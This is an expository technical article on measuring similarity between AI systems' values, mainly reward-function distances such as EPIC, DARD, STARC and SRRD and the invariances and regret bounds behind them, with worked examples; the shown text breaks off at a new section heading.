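# Which differences between two AI systems' values should a similarity measure ignore?

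## What it means for a similarity measure to ignore a difference

A similarity measure for values assigns a number to how alike two AI systems' values are. Researchers use such measures to check whether a reward learned from human feedback matches the intended one, or whether models from different companies have similar values. Every measure ignores some differences, sometimes because its designers proved that those differences cannot affect behaviour, and sometimes because nobody tested the inputs that would have revealed them.

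Whether two systems count as similar can depend on which differences the measure ignores. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) put 3,000 real-world dilemmas to ten frontier language models and found that their value-informed decisions correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. The models also filled in a 40-item values questionnaire, but their answers correlated with their decisions in the dilemmas at only 0.32 on average. The paper also compared the models with 47 human participants. The models' value profiles fall in a separate region from the human ones, mostly because the models give higher scores overall, but both groups rank the values in much the same order. A measure that ignores the overall level of the scores would therefore group the models with the humans, while one that includes it would separate them.

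*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise reports that language models cluster tightly at the edge of the human range. This finding comes from a profile of ten numbers for each person or model, which a mapping algorithm reduces to two dimensions. Two models with the same ten numbers have the same profile, even if they differ in other ways.

### Four stand-ins for a system's values

Nobody can observe values directly, so every comparison uses a proxy for them. The oldest proxy is the reward function, an explicit rule that assigns a number to each step an agent takes. In classical reinforcement learning, a designer writes this rule or learns it from data, then trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Comparing two agents' values then means comparing their reward functions.

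A deployed language model has no such rule that we can inspect. Developers often train language models against a reward model, but that is a separate network, and *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) argues that these reward signals are so complex that the objectives inside them are opaque. The trained model's own preferences and goals are "not explicitly encoded", according to *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Inverse reinforcement learning is a technique for inferring a reward function from a model's behaviour, but many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, so Bou and colleagues recover a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

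The second stand-in is a preference model, which is any model that scores or ranks answers or outcomes, such as a reward model for a language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared several reward models by how they scored responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores differed strikingly in scale and range, but this didn't affect the comparison because it used Kendall's tau, a statistic that depends only on which of two responses scores higher.

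One can also compare what the two systems do in the same situations, instead of comparing scores. Or one can compare their representations, the internal activations that each network produces for a set of inputs. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues write a representation as a table of numbers with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

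### The vocabulary

In the standard setting, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and moves to state $s'$, and the reward function assigns that step the reward $R(s, a, s')$. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by $\gamma$, the third by $\gamma^2$, and so on. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $J(\pi)$ is its average return. An optimal policy is one with the highest $J$.

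For two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$, regret is the value lost, as measured by $R_1$, from optimising $R_2$ instead of $R_1$. If $\pi_1$ is optimal for $R_1$ and $\pi_2$ is optimal for $R_2$, the regret is $J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)$.

Most distances between reward functions are pseudometrics. A pseudometric is never negative, is zero between anything and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality (going from $x$ to $z$ through $y$ is never shorter than going directly). Unlike a metric, it can also be zero between two different things. When two reward functions are at distance zero, the measure completely ignores the differences between them.

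An invariance is a change to a system that leaves a measure's score unchanged. Training objectives have invariances too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt does not change a reward model's training objective. An equivalence class is a set of systems that a measure, or a use, treats as the same.

### When a measure is safe for a use

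Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out when ignoring a difference does harm. Their subject was reward learning, where an algorithm tries to recover a reward function from data such as human choices. They write the data source as a function $f$, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the algorithm gets to observe. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data will tell $R_1$ from $R_2$, so $f$ sorts all reward functions into equivalence classes. They treat the application in the same way, as a function $g$ that returns whatever somebody wants to compute from the reward function, for instance an optimal policy. Reward functions in the same class of $g$ are interchangeable for that purpose. The application can live with the data source's ambiguity exactly when, for all $R_1$ and $R_2$,

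$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In other words, every class of $f$ has to fit inside a single class of $g$. The mathematical name for this relation is refinement.

A similarity measure puts two systems in the same class when the distance between them is zero. The triangle inequality keeps these classes consistent, because if X is at distance zero from Y, and Y is at distance zero from Z, then X is at distance zero from Z. The purpose of the comparison also sorts systems into classes, and its tolerance is the set of differences that don't matter for that purpose. The measure is safe for that purpose only if any two systems it puts in the same class are also equivalent for that purpose.

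When the condition fails, the measure treats some pair of systems as the same even though the use requires telling them apart, which is called a hidden difference. The opposite mismatch is a false alarm, in which the measure reports a distance between two systems that are the same for the use.

Refinement rules out hidden differences but doesn't prevent false alarms. A measure that counted every difference between two systems, down to the last decimal of the last weight, would hide nothing that matters to any use. But it would be useless for nearly every purpose, because no two separately trained systems would count as alike. Klabunde and colleagues set a stricter standard for representations, that a measure be invariant to exactly those transformations that count as equivalence. A measure avoids both errors only when its classes match those of the use. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021),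 in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, put the same demands in statistical terms. They want a measure to have sensitivity to changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity against changes that do not.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's invariances. For example, if a team reduces each system to a ranking of answers, no statistic computed from the rankings can recover the strength of the preferences.

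The purpose of a similarity measure determines which differences it should ignore, and this can't be derived from the measure's mathematics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives two examples. Someone who infers a person's preferences in order to imitate that person can use inaccurate ones as long as they help with the imitation, but someone who wants to understand what the person wants needs the true preferences. A measure that ignores differences irrelevant to imitation can therefore hide differences that matter for understanding.

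### A worked example

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. When the agent can reach A, it goes there, as the user would want, and nobody notices anything wrong. When it is deployed where A is out of reach, it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

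The two measures can give different scores for the same two systems. Suppose system 1 gives A, B and C the utilities 1, 0.6 and 0, and system 2 gives them 1, 0 and 0.6. Both rank A first, so top-choice agreement is 100%. They agree on the order of two of the three pairs but differ on B and C, so pairwise agreement is 2/3.

The Pearson correlation also uses the sizes of the utilities. Both systems have a mean of 0.533. Subtracting it gives 0.467, 0.067, −0.533 for system 1 and 0.467, −0.533, 0.067 for system 2. The products of the two systems' entries for each outcome add up to 0.147, and each system's squared entries add up to 0.507. The correlation $\rho$ is the first sum divided by the second, about 0.29. Gleave and colleagues convert it into the Pearson distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect opposition. The distance here is about 0.60.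 Two uncorrelated sets of utilities would score 0.71, so by this measure the systems have rather little in common.

Whether 100% agreement or a distance of 0.60 better describes the two systems depends on whether A is always available. If it is, the systems act alike, and the distance of 0.60 reflects a difference that doesn't affect their choices. If A can disappear, system 2 picks C where system 1 would pick B. By system 1's values, that choice has a regret of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which top-choice agreement fails to capture.

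System 3 has system 1's utilities multiplied by ten, and system 4 differs from system 1 only in giving B 0.4 instead of 0.6. Each row compares one system with system 1. The last distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences.

| System | Utilities of A, B, C | Top choice | Pairs in same order | Pearson distance | Euclidean distance | Chooses differently from system 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
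| 2 | 1, 0, 0.6 | same | 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | when A is unavailable |
| 3 | 10, 6, 0 | same | 3 of 3 | 0 | 10.5 | never |
| 4 | 1, 0.4, 0 | same | 3 of 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 | when offered some gambles |

System 4 ranks everything as system 1 does, so the two choose alike from any list of certain outcomes. But if they are offered B for sure or a coin flip between A and C, system 1 chooses B and system 4 chooses the flip. The flip is worth 0.5 to both, which is less than B is worth to system 1 and more than B is worth to system 4. Any measure based on rankings misses this difference, while the Pearson distance detects it. Multiplying all of a system's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves its choices among gambles unchanged, and no other kind of change does. This is a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern that Skalse and colleagues build on. The Pearson distance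 ignores the same two changes, so it ignores the right differences for choices among gambles.

Euclidean distance does badly here because it puts system 3, which always makes the same choices as system 1, about twelve times as far from system 1 as it puts system 2. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of raw distances between reward functions and adds that they can also be too small. Scaling a reward function towards zero brings it arbitrarily close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

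Their paper also carries the two errors over from zero distances to small ones, which is needed in practice because real systems almost never score exactly zero. They call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1, R_2).$$

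The left side is the return lost under $R_1$ when somebody uses $R_2$ to choose $\pi_2$ over $\pi_1$. The bracket is the full range of returns under $R_1$. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss relative to that range, which limits hidden differences. A distance is called complete if a matching lower bound also holds. This limits false alarms, because a large distance then always means that the loss is large for some pair of policies.

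A reward distance can be complete only relative to an environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy earns the same return there, so regret is always zero and any nonzero distance between two reward functions is a false positive. No reward distance can avoid this error in every environment.

### Three ways to lose the same difference

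Systems 1 and 2 differ in one respect, the order of B and C. A measure can miss it by three separate routes.

One way to ignore a difference is to cancel a transformation. Suppose a measure treats the names of the outcomes as arbitrary and sorts each system's utilities before comparing them. Both systems' utilities become 1, 0.6, 0, and the distance is zero. Ignoring order is standard practice for neurons, whose numbering inside a network is arbitrary, but it looks foolish for outcomes. Klabunde and colleagues warn against doing it for a classifier's outputs, where a measure that ignored the order of the columns would treat two networks as the same even if each were certain of a different class. Reward distances cancel other transformations, including potential shaping (a bonus for entering a state that is deducted when the agent leaves it) and successor redistribution (moving reward among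 an action's possible next states without changing the average). With cancellation, one can at least see from the formula which differences are ignored and check whether they matter for the intended use before collecting any data.

A measure can also miss the difference because the comparison never samples the inputs where it shows. If every test offers A, systems 1 and 2 behave identically. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines two hypotheses about a system's alignment as behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they lead to the same probabilities for everything the evaluator could observe. They may still diverge anywhere outside that evaluation. Passing a test therefore shows only that a system belongs to the class of systems that would pass, which can include some that nobody would want to deploy. In this case, whether the measure detects the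 difference depends on coverage, meaning which inputs are included and how they are weighted, rather than on the measure's formula.

The last way a measure can ignore a difference is by averaging. Suppose the test has 1,000 menus, one of which lacks A. The systems' disagreement now shows up in the test, but only on that menu, so the agreement score is 99.9%. Average regret is 0.0006, while worst-case regret is still 0.6. The average may suit a product team that cares about typical quality, but not anyone worried about the single bad case. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score for comparing representations, behaves similarly. Ding and colleagues found that it hardly changes when they delete all but the largest directions of variation in a network's activations, even though this removes information from the representation.

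Averaging is not strictly an invariance, because a difference still changes the score slightly. It acts as one when someone sets a threshold and treats any smaller difference as no difference. Systems then no longer divide into separate classes, because each system in a chain can be within the threshold of the next while the first and last are far apart.

The different ways a measure can ignore a difference also need different fixes. Adding test inputs can fill a gap in coverage, but it does nothing about a transformation that the measure cancels out. It can also make the problem with averaging worse. If the test grows to 10,000 menus and still only one lacks A, agreement rises to 99.99%.

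## How reward distances cancel shaping and scale

Two reward functions can differ in nearly every value and still lead an agent to do the same things. A useful distance between reward functions should be zero for such a pair, and the usual way to achieve this is to cancel potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution before measuring. The best-known distances differ mainly in which of these transformations they cancel and how much information about the environment they require to do it.

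### Changes that keep the ranking of policies

Potential shaping starts by giving every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Designers use shaping to speed up training. If the potentials rise towards a goal, the agent collects reward as it makes progress instead of waiting until it arrives.

Over a whole run the extra terms cancel. On entering state $s_1$ the agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. On the next step it loses $\Phi(s_1)$, which discounting turns into $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens at every later state, so only the potential of the starting state is left, and

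$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(S_0)].$$

A policy has no influence over where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) credits Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with first showing that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy, and that no other added reward can guarantee this without extra information about the environment. Their result doesn't cover how easily a training algorithm finds the optimal policy. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case in which all states have the same potential.

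Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's return by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Successor redistribution applies when an action can lead to more than one next state. Suppose an action leads to the left room or the right room with equal probability. A reward function that pays 1 for the left room and 0 for the right gives the action an expected reward of 0.5. So does one that pays 0 and 1, and so does one that pays 101 and −100. Since $J$ is an average over everything that might happen, it depends only on the expected reward

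$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,S')\right],$$

where $\tau(s,a)$ is the environment's probability distribution over next states. Successor redistribution is any change that leaves this quantity alone for every state and action. When Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022, they noted that it permits any change at all to the reward of an impossible transition, which has zero weight in the average. Unlike shaping and scaling, it is tied to a particular environment. If the left room becomes nine times as likely as the right, the reward functions above no longer agree.

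In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, scaling and redistribution turns one into the other, so a distance has no other differences to cancel. Skalse and colleagues base their STARC distances on this theorem.

These transformations can also account for most of the dimensions of the space of reward functions. Skalse and Abate calculate that, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, shaping accounts for $|S|$ dimensions and redistribution for $|S||A|(|S|-1)$. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function is a table of 4,096 numbers. Redistribution accounts for 3,968 dimensions and shaping for another 32, which leaves 96 that affect which policies are better. A raw distance between two such tables therefore mostly measures differences that don't matter in that environment.

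### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to cancel shaping and scale without any knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities. The first step canonicalises each reward function, replacing $R$ with

$$C_{\text{EPIC}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s) + \gamma \bar R(s') - \gamma \bar R.$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in $s$ and moving to an independently drawn next state, and $\bar R$ is the average of $\bar R(s)$ over random states. The person making the comparison chooses the distributions of states and actions.

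Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 takes 1 off the reward of every transition from $s$ to another state. It also takes 1 off $\bar R(s)$, apart from a constant, so subtracting $\bar R(s)$ cancels the change. The term with $s'$ cancels the effect of changing the potential of the state the agent enters, and the last term removes the leftover constant.

The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical forms, weighting transitions by a coverage distribution. The Pearson distance ignores scale, so neither shaping nor scale affects the result.

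A small example shows both steps. There are two states, x and y, and at each time step the agent chooses which one to be in next. $R$ is 1 for choosing y and 0 for choosing x. The discount is 0.9 and all weights are uniform. Giving y a potential of 10 produces the shaped version of $R$.

| Transition | $R$ | Shaped $R$ | Canonical form of $R$ | Canonical form of shaped $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
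| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that starts in x can earn the same total under both reward columns, even though they look like different goals. $R$ gives the agent a reward for every step it spends in y, while the shaped version gives one large reward on arrival, nothing for staying and a penalty for leaving. If the agent moves to y and stays there, it earns 10 under both, as the sum $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ under $R$ and as a single reward under the shaped version. If it alternates between the states, it earns 5.26 under both.

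The correlation between the raw columns is 0.71, which gives a Pearson distance of about 0.38. In the shaped version, the average reward is 5 for leaving x, −5 for leaving y, and 0 overall, so canonicalising changes the reward for the transition from x to y to $10 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 5 - 0 = 0.5$. Under $R$ all these averages are 0.5, so the same transition's reward becomes $1 + 0.45 - 0.5 - 0.45 = 0.5$. The other transitions also match, so the EPIC distance is 0.

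The example also shows that the guarantee depends on where agents start. Under $R$, an agent that starts in y and stays there earns 10, far more than one that starts in x and never leaves. Under the shaped version, both earn 0. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves more generally that, for endless runs, shaping preserves preferences between distributions over runs if and only if they share the same distribution of starting states.

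Ignoring this condition makes an otherwise natural way of comparing rewards unreliable. Gleave and colleagues correlated the total returns that two reward functions give to the same episodes. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line from a random starting point, this gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions. They also searched each equivalence class for its nearest member, which gave 0.58 for the same pair because the search was only approximate. That method took 31 hours for the full set of comparisons. EPIC took under two hours and gave the equivalent pair a distance of less than 0.001.

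A small EPIC distance also limits regret. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for $R_A$ and $R_B$, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The factor $K$ depends on how well the coverage distribution fits the transitions that the two optimal policies make. It must be large enough that $K$ times the coverage of any transition is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If the coverage distribution puts little weight on a transition that an optimal policy makes often, $K$ is large and the bound is weak. With uniform coverage, $K$ is at most $|S|^2|A|$, which is again 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions. So the bound is more useful as a guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does than as an estimate of how much regret to expect.

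In practice, the distance predicted success much better than the constants would suggest. Gleave and colleagues used a maze in which a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Rewards learned by regression and from preference comparisons had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Agents trained on them scored about −5.5 and −5.6 by the true reward, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two adversarial methods of inverse reinforcement learning produced rewards at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and the resulting agents scored −27 and −31. The gap between the good and bad rewards persisted after the researchers moved the wall.

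### DARD

EPIC's canonicalisation averages over transitions between arbitrary pairs of states, including transitions that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written formula usually returns a sensible reward for such transitions. But a learned reward function is typically a neural network trained only on possible transitions, and its output for impossible ones can be close to arbitrary.

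Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the states it averages over:

$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s,N_s) + \gamma \bar R(s',N_{s'}) - \gamma \bar R(N_s,N_{s'}),$$

where $N_s$ is a random next state after $s$, drawn from the model, and $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the average reward for going from $X$ to $Y$ by a random action. The Pearson distance then follows as in EPIC. In the example with x and y, the agent can reach either state from either state, so DARD gives the same canonical forms as EPIC.

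The difference appears with learned rewards. Wulfe and colleagues built a test in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One reward function was a shaped copy of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC. A neural network fitted to the shaped reward had a distance of 0.03 under DARD and 0.69 under EPIC, close to the 0.71 for two uncorrelated rewards. Yet agents trained on this network did at least as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a second environment, a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although agents trained on the first scored 33 and agents trained on the second scored 82. Under DARD the order was correct, but by a small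 margin (0.064 against 0.050).

EPIC's large distances are false alarms only if the environment stays the same. If a deployed robot might encounter transitions that were impossible during training, random rewards for them would be a serious defect. Wulfe and colleagues accept this and assume that the dynamics will remain similar. They also found that DARD works badly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with short time steps, because little is left to compare except noise.

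### STARC

Neither EPIC nor DARD cancels successor redistribution. The Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) distances of Skalse and colleagues do. A STARC distance has three ingredients: a canonicalisation $c$, a norm $n$ and a metric $m$. They combine as

$$s(R) = \frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}, \qquad d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(s(R_1), s(R_2)\right).$$

The canonicalisation must be linear and must give two reward functions the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. Dividing the canonical form by its norm removes scale, except that a form that is zero everywhere stays zero. The metric can be any norm of the difference between the two normalised forms, such as Euclidean distance.

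One canonicalisation that works in practice is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. It takes any fixed policy $\pi$, for example one that acts at random, and computes

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ first and following $\pi$ after that. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference the advantage of the action. Both quantities depend only on expected rewards, so redistribution leaves them unchanged. Shaping lowers both by exactly $\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the subtraction.

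In the two-state example, if an agent chooses at random, both states have a value of 5 under $R$, while x has a value of 5 and y has a value of −5 under the shaped version. For the transition from x to y, $Q^\pi$ is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$ under $R$ and $10 + 0.9 \times (-5) = 5.5$ under the shaped version. Subtracting the value of x leaves 0.5 in both cases. The other entries in the table again match, so the STARC distance is also 0.

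Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. Soundness is the upper bound on lost return given earlier. Completeness is the matching lower bound: there is a positive constant $L$, which depends on the environment but not on the reward functions, such that some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

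The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies alike. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors, so STARC is more or less the definitive choice for a single, fixed environment and this notion of regret.

Each policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. Its return $J(\pi)$ is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these lists, and better policies lie further along it. STARC in effect measures the angle between two such directions, after removing the components along which policies cannot differ. When the angle is small, a policy that does well under one reward function also does well under the other.

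*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC distance that runs from 0, when two reward functions rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions score near 0.5, so a score of 0.5 is what an unrelated pair would get by chance and doesn't mean that the two half agree.

### Why EPIC fails STARC's test

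EPIC has neither of STARC's bounds. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general, and both failures are easy to reproduce with two states, two actions, a discount of 0.9 and uniform weights on all eight combinations of state, action and next state.

The false alarm occurs with two reward functions that give reward for only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays where it is and 0.1 if it ends up in the other state. The second reverses these values. Whatever the transition probabilities, each gives a positive expected reward for that action and zero for anything else. Both therefore rank policies by how often they take the action, with discounting, and the rankings agree in every possible environment. Yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.70, almost exactly the distance between two uncorrelated reward functions, while the STARC distance is 0.

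An example of the hidden difference uses x and y again, but with rewards that depend on both what the agent chooses and where it ends up. One reward function gives 1 whenever the agent chooses y and arrives there, and the other gives -1. Both also give 100 when the agent chooses y from x but stays in x, which never happens. The two functions rank all policies in opposite orders, but the shared 100 dominates both canonical forms, so the EPIC distance between them is 0.01.

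This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, which is proportional to the size of $R_A$ over all transitions, including impossible ones. The 100 makes that size large. If $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the rewards, the bound allows a regret of nearly 500 in a world where the agent can lose at most 10. STARC's bounds are relative to the returns that policies can achieve, and an impossible transition has no effect on those.

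DARD fails in a milder way. Skalse and colleagues describe three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does, and two reward functions that give zero reward for every step of the cycle, so every policy has a return of 0 under both. The reward functions differ only on impossible transitions, but the DARD distance between them is still positive, because the last term of the canonicalisation can pair a state with one that cannot follow it. Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for DARD, and it is unclear whether one exists.

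How much this counts against EPIC depends on what the comparison is for. EPIC is meant to give a distance that still applies when the transition probabilities change. If choosing y could sometimes fail, the reward of 100 would be a strong preference that both systems share, and it would be reasonable to call them similar. STARC's standard is right for someone who knows the environment and expects it to stay the same.

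### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances empirically. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, along with pairs of random reward functions. Some of the rewards were rescaled or shaped copies. To get close pairs as well as distant ones, they moved step by step from one member of each pair towards the other. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they computed the regret of optimising one reward instead of the other, averaged over both directions. They then checked how well this regret correlated with each distance.

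The results below all use the Euclidean norm, both for normalising and for measuring the distance.

| What the distance cancels | Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0.304 |
| Scale | none | 0.618 |
| Shaping and scale | EPIC | 0.778 |
| Shaping and scale | DARD | 0.782 |
| Shaping, redistribution and scale | VAL (STARC) | 0.856 |
| Shaping and redistribution | VAL, without normalising | 0.146 |

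The last row shows, surprisingly, that even the full canonicalisation is almost useless here without normalisation. The researchers multiplied most of their random rewards by factors of up to 10, so differences in scale outweighed all others.

STARC's lead over EPIC is fairly robust. VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms that the team tried. But the choice of norm can matter as much as the choice of what to cancel. With one bad combination, the score for EPIC's canonicalisation fell from 0.778 to 0.052. The highest score, 0.876, went to a version of VAL that cancels shaping but skips the step that removes redistribution. Its norm weights transitions by their probability, so impossible transitions count for nothing, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that this may do much the same job as the skipped step. The experiment also suited STARC in one respect,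 since every reward was an exact table in a known environment, so it provides little evidence about learned rewards.

A second test, in a continuous environment, shows that estimated distances can differ from those the theory predicts. Skalse and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, and compared the standard reward with several variants. Here the distance runs from 0 to 2, and they had to estimate it from samples.

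| Variant of the standard reward | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the standard reward | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the shaped copy's true distance is 0, so the estimate of 0.90 is a large error. Skalse and colleagues attribute it to sampling noise. The estimator adds up absolute values, so errors in either direction increase the distance and cannot cancel out. As a result, the estimate is only approximately invariant, although the exact distance is fully so. Skalse and colleagues reasonably say this is not a problem for ranking rewards. But a team that decided in advance to reject any learned reward more than 0.5 from the intended one would reject the shaped copy, even though it is a perfect match.

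### When few transitions have known rewards

The formulas above also require rewards for transitions that logged data often doesn't include. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, describe a grid of 100 cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between cells, but the agent can make fewer than 400 of them, no matter how long it runs.

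Missing transitions prevent shaping from cancelling fully. The usual sampling version of EPIC estimates the average reward for leaving a state by adding up the available rewards and dividing by the number there would be if none were missing. If many are missing, the average is too small and removes only part of the shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, to which they added random shaping. The underlying reward never changed, so a transition's canonical value should have been the same in every trial. Over 1,000 trials, its standard deviation was 0 with all transitions present, but leftover shaping raised it to 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

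Their remedy is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which canonicalises with

$$\begin{aligned} C_{\text{SRRD}}(R)(s,a,s') = {} & R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s,S_2) + \gamma \bar R(s',S_1) \\ & - \gamma\left[\bar R(S_3,S_4) + \bar R(S_2,S_6) - \bar R(S_3,S_6)\right] \\ & + \gamma^2\left[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\right]. \end{aligned}$$

As before, $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the average reward for going from $X$ to $Y$. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are states that follow $s'$ and $s$, as in DARD. $S_3$ covers all starting states in the sample and $S_4$ the states that follow them, which restores EPIC's wider coverage. $S_5$ and $S_6$ are states that follow $S_1$ and $S_2$. Without the four terms that contain $S_5$ or $S_6$, the potentials of $S_1$ to $S_4$ would remain in the result. Those four terms cancel them. Most of the terms require transitions of the kind that the data already contain. The final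 step is again to take the Pearson distance.

Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper limits on how much shaping can remain in the canonical reward, relative to that reward's size. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the limit is $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/3Z$ for SRRD. The proof assumes that almost no ordinary forward transitions are missing. The limits describe worst cases, so they don't show which method does better on a given dataset.

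The experiments support this. On 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and the bouncing-balls task, the researchers sampled rewards from a reward function and a shaped copy of it, so the true distance between the two was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer samples than DARD, which generally needed fewer than EPIC. When agents could only move to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC did almost as badly as a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

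They also used the distances to recognise agents. A classifier compared an unknown agent's reward function with labelled examples and guessed the agent from the closest ones. They tested this in seven settings, including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four sources of rewards in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. On hand-specified rewards in StarCraft II, classification with SRRD was 76.5% accurate, against 67.4% with EPIC and 69.5% with DARD. The advantage was smaller for rewards from inverse reinforcement learning, which may contain distortions other than potential shaping that none of these methods removes. Recognising an agent is a different task from predicting regret, so these accuracies can't be compared with the correlations in the STARC experiment.

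None of these comparisons include STARC. Nyanhongo and colleagues left it out because VAL requires a policy's value function, and computing one can take about as much work as training an agent, which is the work direct comparison is supposed to avoid. SRRD isn't designed to cancel successor redistribution. STARC has the stronger guarantees if a simulator and enough compute are available, but SRRD is the better-tested choice when there is only a log of past transitions. Nobody has yet measured how much accuracy SRRD loses.

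## When ignored reward differences change behaviour

Shaping, scaling and successor redistribution do not change the ranking of policies when the environment and discount rate are fixed. If either changes, or if training does more than maximise reward, differences that a reward distance ignores can affect behaviour.

### New transition probabilities

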